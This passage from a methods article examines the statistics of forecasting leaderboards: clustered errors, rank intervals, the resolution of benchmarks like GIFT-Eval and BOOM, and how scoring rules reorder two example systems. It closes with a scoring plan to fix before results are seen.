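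clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, the sum is about zero and the standard error barely changes. If they are always identical, each cluster counts as a single question. If a test has 100 clusters of ten questions and scores within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent questions, so the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 180 independent ones.

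Clustering related questions can change which differences between models count as reliable. Kotawala compared each pair of adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 exam questions. The test could not reliably separate four of the nine pairs. When he grouped the questions by their 14 subjects, that number rose to six.

Linked questions also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test that asks models about US politics in 2025 as if it were 2023, when the presidential election looked even. A model that bases every answer on one candidate winning has a 50 per cent chance of doing extremely well. It is therefore more likely to top the leaderboard than a model that reports honest probabilities, however many questions the test contains.

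### Ranks with margins

A leaderboard compares many pairs at once, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. With nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37 per cent. The Holm correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

A rank interval gives the places a system could plausibly hold. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build it by counting how many systems are significantly better or worse than a given system. If two of ten systems are significantly better and three are significantly worse, its place lies between third and seventh. In their simulations with some equally good systems, these intervals contained the true rank 98 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for intervals from bootstrapping the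 ranks. Bootstrapping did worse because random noise puts tied systems in a definite order.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a related method that draws an interval around each model's average rank. A pretrained model had the best average rank in six of their seven groups of series, but they claim only five wins, because the differences on exchange rates could be due to chance. On electricity, the old Theta method ranked first and six others were statistically tied with it.

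These intervals are also too narrow if the rows are related. Islam and Mohammed had up to eight forecast dates per customer. Two methods' average ranks had to be 0.37 apart to count as different when they used all the dates, and 0.92 apart when they used one date per customer.

### What forecasting leaderboards can resolve

Leaderboards for time-series models rank models in a strict order using a limited collection of datasets. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated how small a difference between models can be detected with those datasets. Their tool, Vernier, uses a leaderboard's published scores and counts each data source as one independent observation. For each pair of adjacent models in the top ten, it multiplies the clustered standard error of the gap between their scores by about 3. With many sources the multiplier would be 2.8, but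 it is slightly higher here because there are so few. The median of the nine results is the leaderboard's resolution.

On 7 September 2026, GIFT-Eval ranked 128 entries by their mean rank over 97 tasks from 28 datasets. Its resolution, the smallest difference the datasets can detect, was 6.8 rank places, while the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 0.91. The top ten spanned 11.0 places, less than twice the resolution. Among neighbours, only ninth and tenth place differed significantly, and that difference was not significant after the Holm correction.

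Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of datasets. For the median pair, the gap was 6.9 times too small to detect, so detecting it would take 6.9², or about 48, times as many datasets, roughly 1,340 in total. Sikder and Pillutla consider this a low estimate because scores varied more on the *fev-bench* datasets that GIFT-Eval does not use.

The table shows their results for six leaderboards. A ratio above 1 means the typical gap between neighbouring entries is too small to detect. The last column counts pairs in the top ten that swapped places although nobody had rerun either entry.

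| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Resolution divided by median gap | Neighbouring pairs separated | Pairs reversed under rank-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 | 20 |
| *fev-bench* | 39 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 | 2 |
| *fev-bench-mini* | 15 | 7.0 | 1 of 9 | Not tested |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 | 19 | 0 of 9 | 8 |
| TIME | 39 | 11 | 0 of 9 | 13 |
| BOOM, by series | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 | Not tested |
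| BOOM, by domain | 23 | 2.0 | 5 of 9 | Not tested |

BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of monitoring data from computer systems, is the only benchmark that separates all nine pairs of neighbouring models in its top ten. That result depends on treating its 2,554 series as independent, but series from the same kind of system may rise and fall together. When Sikder and Pillutla grouped the series into 23 domains, only five of the nine pairs separated. One domain holds 44 per cent of the rows.

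Rules based on ranks, which depend on the other entries, reversed the order of 43 pairs of entries in 226 updates of four leaderboards. For example, on GIFT-Eval, limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent had mean ranks of 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85. Adding three unrelated entries changed these to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, reversing the order of all three. The geometric mean of errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast reversed no pairs, because it uses only each entry's own errors and a fixed benchmark.

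The ranking rule also determines how many entries share the lead. Under mean rank, the tests could not separate three GIFT-Eval entries, including the leader. Under the geometric mean, they could not separate 17. All of the displayed top ten are agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasters for each series, and nine of them declare no code for reproducing their results. Google's TimesFM-3, which anyone can download, is among the 17 but not the three, so a company choosing between a pipeline and a downloadable model would get a different answer from each rule.

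The geometric mean is harder to test. In 28 of the 45 pairs of entries in the top ten, a single dataset supplied more than half of the estimated variance, and the usual clustered test had a false-alarm rate of about 16 per cent instead of the intended 5. A signed-rank test on each dataset's average had a false-alarm rate of 5.6 per cent and put 16 entries in the leading group. However, it tests whether the typical dataset favours one entry, which is not quite the same as testing the published average.

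Wen and colleagues used a bootstrap to compare their plain transformer with leading models on GIFT-Eval. Its MASE was 1.013 times that of Chronos-2, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.987 to 1.041. This interval is probably too narrow, because they resampled 55 combinations of dataset and frequency, which treats the hourly and daily versions of one dataset as separate sources. A wider interval would also include 1, so the test would still not distinguish the two models.

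All these tests check whether the ranking would stay the same with another reasonable choice of datasets. Someone who cares only about GIFT-Eval's 28 datasets can use its ranking without them.

### How each model was run

Resampling published scores cannot reveal an effect that is the same on every dataset, such as the effect of how much history a model received. Sikder and Pillutla ran four models on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks, first with the history length in the leaderboard's reference code and then with only the last 512 values. The shorter history raised the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto by 15.3 per cent each and of Moirai-2.0 by 6.2 per cent. Chronos-Bolt's rise of 2.7 per cent could be chance. On the same tasks, errors in the displayed top ten differed by 11.8 per cent from best to worst. But the intervals for the two largest effects extend down to about 4 per cent, so the experiment does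 not establish that history length changes errors by more than the gap between first and tenth place.

In 13 of 48 runs, the model received less history than its documented settings specified, usually because the series was too short. Toto did 5.5 per cent worse with one point forecast than with the median of 256 samples. Sikder and Pillutla want every entry to state the history received, the averaging rule, the evaluation windows, any scaling of the inputs and the number of samples.

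Settings affect language models' scores too. Qin and Andriushchenko found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high improved its log interval score from 7.45 to 6.74, an improvement more than twice as large as the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark.

### How scoring choices move real rankings

Islam and Mohammed kept the sales data and forecasting methods fixed and changed only the scoring. Their company's existing method, which takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent growth, ranked second of 19 methods on the market total and 23rd of 25 on individual customers. To check that the different sets of methods were not responsible, they repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and dates. The existing method ranked second on the market total and 17th on individual customers.

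Total spending changes by about 7 per cent in a typical month, while the typical customer's spending changes by 32 per cent, because customers' ups and downs cancel out in the total. Simple methods forecast the total well. Weighting customers by their spending raised the method only to 20th, so equal weights do not explain its drop in rank. In the M5 data, a similar method ranked first of seven on Walmart's total sales and last on single products in single stores.

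The choice of datasets can also change a ranking. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that a researcher free to pick six datasets could present 77 per cent of the models as among the top three.

A ranking can also hold when the test data are regenerated but change with the forecast horizon. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) created new test series by strengthening patterns such as trends in benchmark data. When they regenerated the short-horizon series with different random numbers, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.987. But Toto 2.0's average rank worsened from 2.1 on short horizons to 5.4 on long ones.

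### The verdict on A and B under every rule

The next table shows the results for A and B. Lower scores are better, except for the FutureX score. The last column gives one change that reverses their order, along with the new scores where the change yields specific values.

| Rule | A | B | First | A change that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,750 | A | Bitcoin in thousands of dollars: 751, 252 |
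| Root mean squared error | 1,581 | 3,041 | A | Bitcoin in thousands of dollars: 1,500, 500 |
| WAPE (per cent) | 3.4 | 5.9 | A | Bitcoin in thousands of dollars: 19.9, 6.7 |
| MAPE (per cent) | 131 | 78 | B | Ask for the level of GDP and the change in Bitcoin: 12, 40 |
| sMAPE (per cent) | 41 | 33 | B | The same rewording: 13, 52 |
| MASE | 0.64 | 0.48 | B | Divide Bitcoin by one-day changes: 0.73, 1.04 |
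| OWA | 0.67 | 0.52 | B | Divide Bitcoin by one-day changes: 0.64, 0.65 |
| Mean relative error | 0.48 | 0.57 | A | Last year's admissions as benchmark: 1.08, 0.77 |
| Median relative error | 0.53 | 0.29 | B | Last year's admissions as benchmark: 0.53, 0.67 |
| Geometric mean relative error | 0.45 | 0.40 | B | Equal weight per subject: 0.43, 0.44 |
| UMBRAE | 0.46 | 0.44 | B | Bitcoin has more than 27 per cent of the weight |
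| Mean rank | 1.75 | 1.25 | B | Three more entrants: 1.75, 2.00 |
| Error divided by entrants' average | 1.09 | 0.91 | B | One more entrant: 0.79, 0.97 |
| Pairwise relative skill | 0.53 | 0.35 | B | Divide Bitcoin by one-day changes: 0.48, 0.52 |
| Difficulty-adjusted error | −0.15 | −0.31 | B | Divide Bitcoin by one-day changes: −0.40, −0.09 |
| CRPS | 928 | 1,155 | A | Bitcoin in thousands of dollars: 449, 260 |
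| CRPS divided by past change | 0.42 | 0.33 | B | Divide Bitcoin by one-day changes: 0.60, 0.67 |
| Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS | – | 0.08 ahead | B | Bitcoin has more than 48 per cent of the weight |
| Log score or peer score | – | 0.12 ahead | B | Bitcoin has more than 48 per cent of the weight |
| Log interval score, without growth | 0.37 | 0.41 | A | 50 per cent intervals instead of 90: 0.18, 0.17 |
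| FutureX score | 0.49 | 0.74 | B | Bitcoin has more than 48 per cent of the weight |
| Brier score at the last value | 0.083 | 0.108 | A | Bitcoin threshold of 95,000 dollars: 0.058, 0.050 |

B comes first in 15 rows and A in seven, but these counts are not a valid way to compare them because the rows are not independent evidence. All 22 rules score the same four outcomes, and several are closely related.

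The last column is more useful. A rule should be dropped if its ranking depends on whether Bitcoin is quoted in dollars or thousands of dollars, which excludes the raw averages and WAPE. MAPE and sMAPE should also be dropped because rewording a question reverses their rankings, as should the rules that depend on who else entered.

Scaling a sixteen-day Bitcoin forecast by one-day changes is a mistake, so a reversal that results from it does not count against MASE or the scaled CRPS. When both use changes over sixteen days, MASE ranks B first unless Bitcoin has more than 40 per cent of the weight, and the scaled CRPS does so unless Bitcoin has more than 47 per cent. People can still disagree about how much weight Bitcoin should have, because that depends on who is using the forecasts. With only four questions, the ranking remains uncertain whichever rule is used.

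### A scoring plan to write before the results are seen

With this many rules, someone who chooses a rule after seeing the scores can usually find one that favours the system they prefer. Writing a plan beforehand prevents this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi fixed their list of series in advance, and Sikder and Pillutla fixed their main tests. The plan below would suit a test that mixes quantities like those in the example.

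| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast requested | Nine quantiles, including the median, in a stated unit | Systems know which numbers to report |
| Loss | Average pinball loss | Honest quantiles get the best expected score |
| Normaliser | Average past change over the same horizon, or a range fixed with the question if it has no series | Removes the unit without using the outcome |
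| Benchmark | Last value, or last season's where a pattern repeats, with a spread taken from past changes | Shows whether a system has any skill |
| Zeros and gaps | A minimum normaliser for each unit, and the benchmark's score for missing forecasts | Limits extreme scores from series that hardly move, and the reward for skipping hard questions |
| Average | Arithmetic mean of the normalised losses, divided by the benchmark's mean at the end | New entrants cannot reorder old ones |
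| Weights | Equal per independent source, unless users' costs are known | A source with many questions cannot decide the result |
| Uncertainty | Paired test on source averages with a Holm correction, and the smallest gain worth having | Related questions do not count as separate evidence |
| Alternative rule | Geometric mean of the source averages | Tests whether a few large losses decide the order |

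If the alternative rule reverses two systems, or the test cannot separate them, the leaderboard should show them as tied.

For A and B, CRPS can replace the average pinball loss, and unemployment and growth count as one source because both depend on the same economy. B's skill score is then 0.54 and A's is 0.46. B also ranks first under the alternative rule, with an error 12 per cent lower than A's. But B leads on only two of three sources, so the two systems would count as tied under the plan.
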